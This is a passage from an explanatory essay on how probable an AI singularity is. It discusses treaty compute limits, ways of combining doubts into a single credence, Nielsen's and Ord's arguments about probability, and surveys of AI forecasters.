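or about two years, to reach the limit. Someone who hid a group of chips just small enough to escape monitoring would therefore find it very slow to train a forbidden model.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, twenty times the proposed maximum. But if software efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated for the recent past, developers could train an equally capable model within the limit in less than three years. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Enforcing that ban would be much harder than counting chips, because a few people can work out a better algorithm on paper, although they would still need chips to test it on a large scale.

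Of these four efforts, only MIRI's treaty is designed in enough detail to prevent a singularity, and it would do so only while the major powers enforced it. MIRI acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist. Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), an interview with MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, raises two considerations for governments. Superintelligence might speed up medicine and science, but it would also give unprecedented power to whoever controlled it. That power gives each government reason to want superintelligence and to fear that a rival will get it first. In Grace's game, governments with both motives might accept a treaty if they could verify that the others were obeying it, and would otherwise race.

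## How much confidence each kind of doubt can bear

A government deciding whether to join such a treaty needs a rough idea of how likely a singularity is. Its advisers may suspect that the idea is confused, that nobody could carry it out, and that something would stop it anyway, without being sure of any of these. They can combine such partial doubts into one credence, a degree of confidence from 0 to 1, by multiplying three probabilities:

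credence = P(coherent) × P(practicable, if coherent) × P(nothing stops it, if practicable).

Physical limits belong in the second factor, since nobody can do what the laws of nature exclude. The answer also depends on the deadline, so suppose it is 2100. An adviser is 95% sure that the idea makes sense. If it does, she thinks it 60% likely that people and machines could bring about a singularity by then, and if they could, she gives it a 70% chance of escaping bans, wars and loss of interest. Her credence is

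0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.40.

Of the other 60 percentage points, 5 come from the chance that the idea is incoherent, 38 from the chance that it is coherent but out of reach, and 17 from the chance that something stops it from happening. The inputs are only illustrative. The table varies one factor at a time to show how much each matters.

| Factor | Adviser's value | Range to try | Resulting credence |
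|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 0.95 | 0.85 to 1 | 36% to 42% |
| Practicable | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 13% to 60% |
| Nothing stops it | 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 23% to 51% |

Practicability affects the result most. It is the smallest of the three factors, so adding 0.1 to it raises the product more than adding 0.1 to either of the others. It also has the widest range, because most estimates of the returns to AI research are compatible with both an explosion and a slowdown. A very low value for coherence is harder to defend, since a critic would have to show that every reasonable definition of an intelligence explosion fails.

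The factors are not independent. If experiments showed that AI could improve itself with very few chips, the adviser should raise her estimate of practicability and also expect a ban to be harder to enforce. Raising both factors to 0.8 would bring her credence to 61%.

### Nielsen's range

In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, a blog post from before 2011, the physicist Michael Nielsen also multiplies three probabilities, but his are for successive stages of the process. He asks which values a reasonable person could hold and doesn't defend exact ones.

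| Stage | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| Computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Those computers rapidly make themselves far more intelligent than people | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| The world changes beyond recognition as a result | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.2% to 73% | 1% to 51% |

A singularity in the core sense requires only the first two stages, and Nielsen's widest ranges imply a 1% to 81% probability that both occur.

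Nielsen avoids extreme probabilities mainly because people tend to be overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were completely certain how to spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. He argues that giving human-level AI a 1% chance would imply a deep understanding of how human thought differs from computing, which nobody had, and that giving it a 99% chance would imply knowing that no serious obstacle lay ahead.

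His stages do not correspond to the three kinds of doubt. At the human-level AI stage, for example, he allows both for an unknown physical effect that is very hard to engineer and for a collapse of civilisation. His method therefore gives a probability of failure without showing whether the failure would be practical or contingent.

A commenter on the post found a weakness in the method. Suppose someone splits the last stage in two by adding a requirement that the machines care about the physical world at all. If each new step gets the same range of 0.2 to 0.9, their combined range is 0.04 to 0.81, and Nielsen's lower limit drops from 0.2% to 0.04%, although nothing about the world has changed. Nielsen replied that splitting a stage cannot change its probability. That is mathematically true, but people's estimates will reflect it only if they give the smaller steps higher probabilities, and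 someone who gives every step a middling value will not. The three-doubt formula has the same weakness if people divide practicability into chips, electricity, data, money and algorithms and then guess at each.

Another commenter worried that the method would give a respectable probability to anything we know little about, such as a teacup in the sky. Nielsen answered with a version of Bertrand Russell's teapot, this one orbiting Saturn. He argued that we know a lot about how a teapot could get there. It would have to travel on one of a very few spacecraft, and engineers control their weight so tightly that they would notice a teapot on board. So a very low probability can be reasonable, but we need knowledge to justify it.

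### Why a proof rarely justifies zero

Some critics would say that they have such knowledge, in the form of a proof. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why even a proof should rarely take a person's credence to zero. An argument gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

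P(X) = P(X, if A) × P(A) + P(X, if not A) × P(not A).

An argument that X is impossible makes the first term zero but leaves the second. Suppose you are 95% sure of an argument that there can never be a singularity, and would give a singularity a 30% chance if the argument turned out to be flawed. Your credence should be

0 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015,

or 1.5%. To bring it down to one in a million, you would have to be 99.9997% sure of the argument.

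Few arguments deserve so much trust. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that biomedical journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of their papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top journals. Another study sampled papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* and found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

Ord and colleagues recommend judging an argument's theory, its model and its calculations separately. In the attempted proofs that machines cannot match people, the theory and the calculations are very secure. Most of the doubt concerns the model, meaning the premise that links a theorem to real machines. Someone who is 99.99% sure of Gödel's theorem but only 50% sure that it applies to AI systems in the way Lucas needs can be at most about 50% sure of his conclusion. The proof that there is no largest prime needs no such link,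 and people have checked it for more than two thousand years, so the remaining doubt about it is too small to matter.

An independent second argument can lower the credence in a singularity further. If each argument is 95% likely to be sound, the chance that both fail is 0.25%, and a fallback of 30% then gives a credence of 0.075%. Lucas and Penrose don't supply two independent arguments, because both rely on the same theorem and on the claim that people can see truths that a machine cannot prove. Independence can also help a sceptic whose arguments are individually weak. If five independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being sound, there is a 41% chance that at least one is.

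The formula also lowers the confidence of people who think a singularity is certain. If you are 95% sure of an argument that it must happen, and would give it a 30% chance if the argument were wrong, your credence should be 96.5%. A small chance of error hardly changes middling estimates.

### What forecasters have been asked

Surveys offer a check on one person's guesses, as long as they ask the right question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026. It covered AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record of prediction. The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists and, if so, in which year. To qualify, a commercially available system would have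 to meet two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this an 80% chance. Their median years, assuming it happens, were 2050 and 2047. So an expert who gives an 80% chance overall, and thinks 2050 is the halfway point if it happens, gives only a 40% chance that it will happen by 2050.

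The question also asks what a panel will agree on, which may differ from what is true. Readers had earlier found an error involving this kind of framing in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute revised both the post and the report it introduced. A footnote in the 2026 post also gives a much stricter definition, a system that outperforms the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

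*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of American adults and 91% of Anthropic employees expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, so every one of the 91% might think such a discovery only slightly more likely than not. The employees know the technology well, but people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to work for an AI company.

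Neither survey question was about a singularity. The institute's was about a level of ability, close to Chalmers's first premise, and the Nobel question was about a single achievement. AI could reach both without ever designing a better AI, or the series of better designs could stall soon afterwards. To estimate the probability of a singularity from the institute's 80%, one would have to multiply it by the chance that such a system leads to superintelligence, which is the disputed part.

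Another of Anthropic's questions is more relevant. More than half of the employees think AI could do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of American workers think so about their own jobs. Since much of Anthropic's work is building AI, many of those employees are in effect predicting that AI could do most of the work of building its successors. They are not predicting that each generation will arrive faster than the last, or that the process will reach superintelligence.

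METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot survey that addressed the feedback loop directly, in which 8 forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate in several hypothetical situations. Conditional questions like these are the right kind for estimating whether a singularity is practically possible, but 18 people are too few to represent expert opinion.

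The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how large AI's effects would be by 2040, using a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. On average, experts gave an 11% chance to the top level, comparable to the rise of humans, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. A singularity would probably reach that level, but the question does not specify the cause of such an effect.

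Forecasters have recently underestimated AI in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Lean community certified Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026, about a year after the report appeared. This is a reason to expect some forecasts of AI's abilities to be too cautious. It is weaker evidence about runaway improvement, because mathematics is unusually easy to check. The report also found that the experts disagreed widely, and that most of their forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

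### Who has to prove what

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who expect a singularity, because extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. He calls a claim extraordinary if it has a low probability before anyone looks at the specific evidence. He says it is not enough to show that the necessary growth is physically possible, or that the evidence does not rule it out. Until someone provides strong evidence, he thinks a low credence is appropriate.

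Given that definition, the principle follows from probability theory. Suppose a piece of evidence is ten times as likely to appear if a singularity is coming as if it is not. A person who starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, which the evidence changes to 10 to 99, or about 9%. A person who starts at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, which become 10 to 4, or about 71%. The two can agree completely about the evidence and still assign very different probabilities to a singularity.

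So the dispute is about the starting probability. Thorstad starts low because growth as fast and as long as a singularity needs is rare. Nielsen would reply that starting very low already assumes an understanding of intelligence that nobody has. Saying a singularity will *never* happen is also a strong claim, since it covers every attempt by every future civilisation. A forecast of none by 2040 needs much less support.

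In the 2020 version of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Müller argues that even readers who find the arguments against a singularity compelling should accept a significant possibility that they are wrong. He adds that a singularity would have such a large impact that it deserves discussion even if its probability is very low. His 2026 revision makes the same point about the risk of human extinction from AI, but doesn't apply it to the singularity as such. Müller and Thorstad can both be right, because Thorstad is talking about what to believe and Müller about what is worth discussing, and a large impact can be a reason to study an outcome without making it more probable.

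Critics object that this reasoning gives too much weight to tiny probabilities. In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a quadrillion dollars. If you give his promise even a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true, it is worth an expected $1,000, so by this reasoning you should hand over the wallet. Anyone could demand attention for any fantasy in the same way, by making its consequences large enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on public risk assessment, argues that a huge possible disaster lowers the bar for taking a warning seriously. It answers the objection by saying that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

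That reply works only if the claimed probabilities are reasonable. The formula from Ord and colleagues can also too easily produce a probability high enough to take seriously. The 1.5% in the earlier example depended on a fallback of 30%. With a fallback of one in a million, as might suit Russell's teapot, the result would be one in twenty million. Anyone who wants a singularity taken seriously because an argument against it might be wrong therefore also has to defend the fallback with evidence about AI.

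### From "possible" to "likely", and from "unlikely" to "impossible"

Showing that a singularity is possible does not show that it is likely. If someone proved to the adviser that the idea is coherent, her credence would rise only from 40% to 42%. If engineers showed her a workable route to a singularity by 2100, it would rise no higher than 70%, because people might still choose not to take the route. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also distinguishes possibility from likelihood, saying that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. Both statements are compatible with a credence of 20% or of 80%.

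People also mistake "unlikely" for "impossible". The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that in a forecasting tournament that began in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. Experts gave it 8.6%. One surprise doesn't prove that 2.3% was a bad forecast, since about one in 43 events with that probability should happen. But anyone who had rounded the figure down to zero would have made no plans for that outcome.

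Rounding down is especially risky when the forecast covers a short period. If a singularity had an independent 2% chance of beginning each year, it would be unlikely in any one year but would have a 64% chance of beginning within fifty years.
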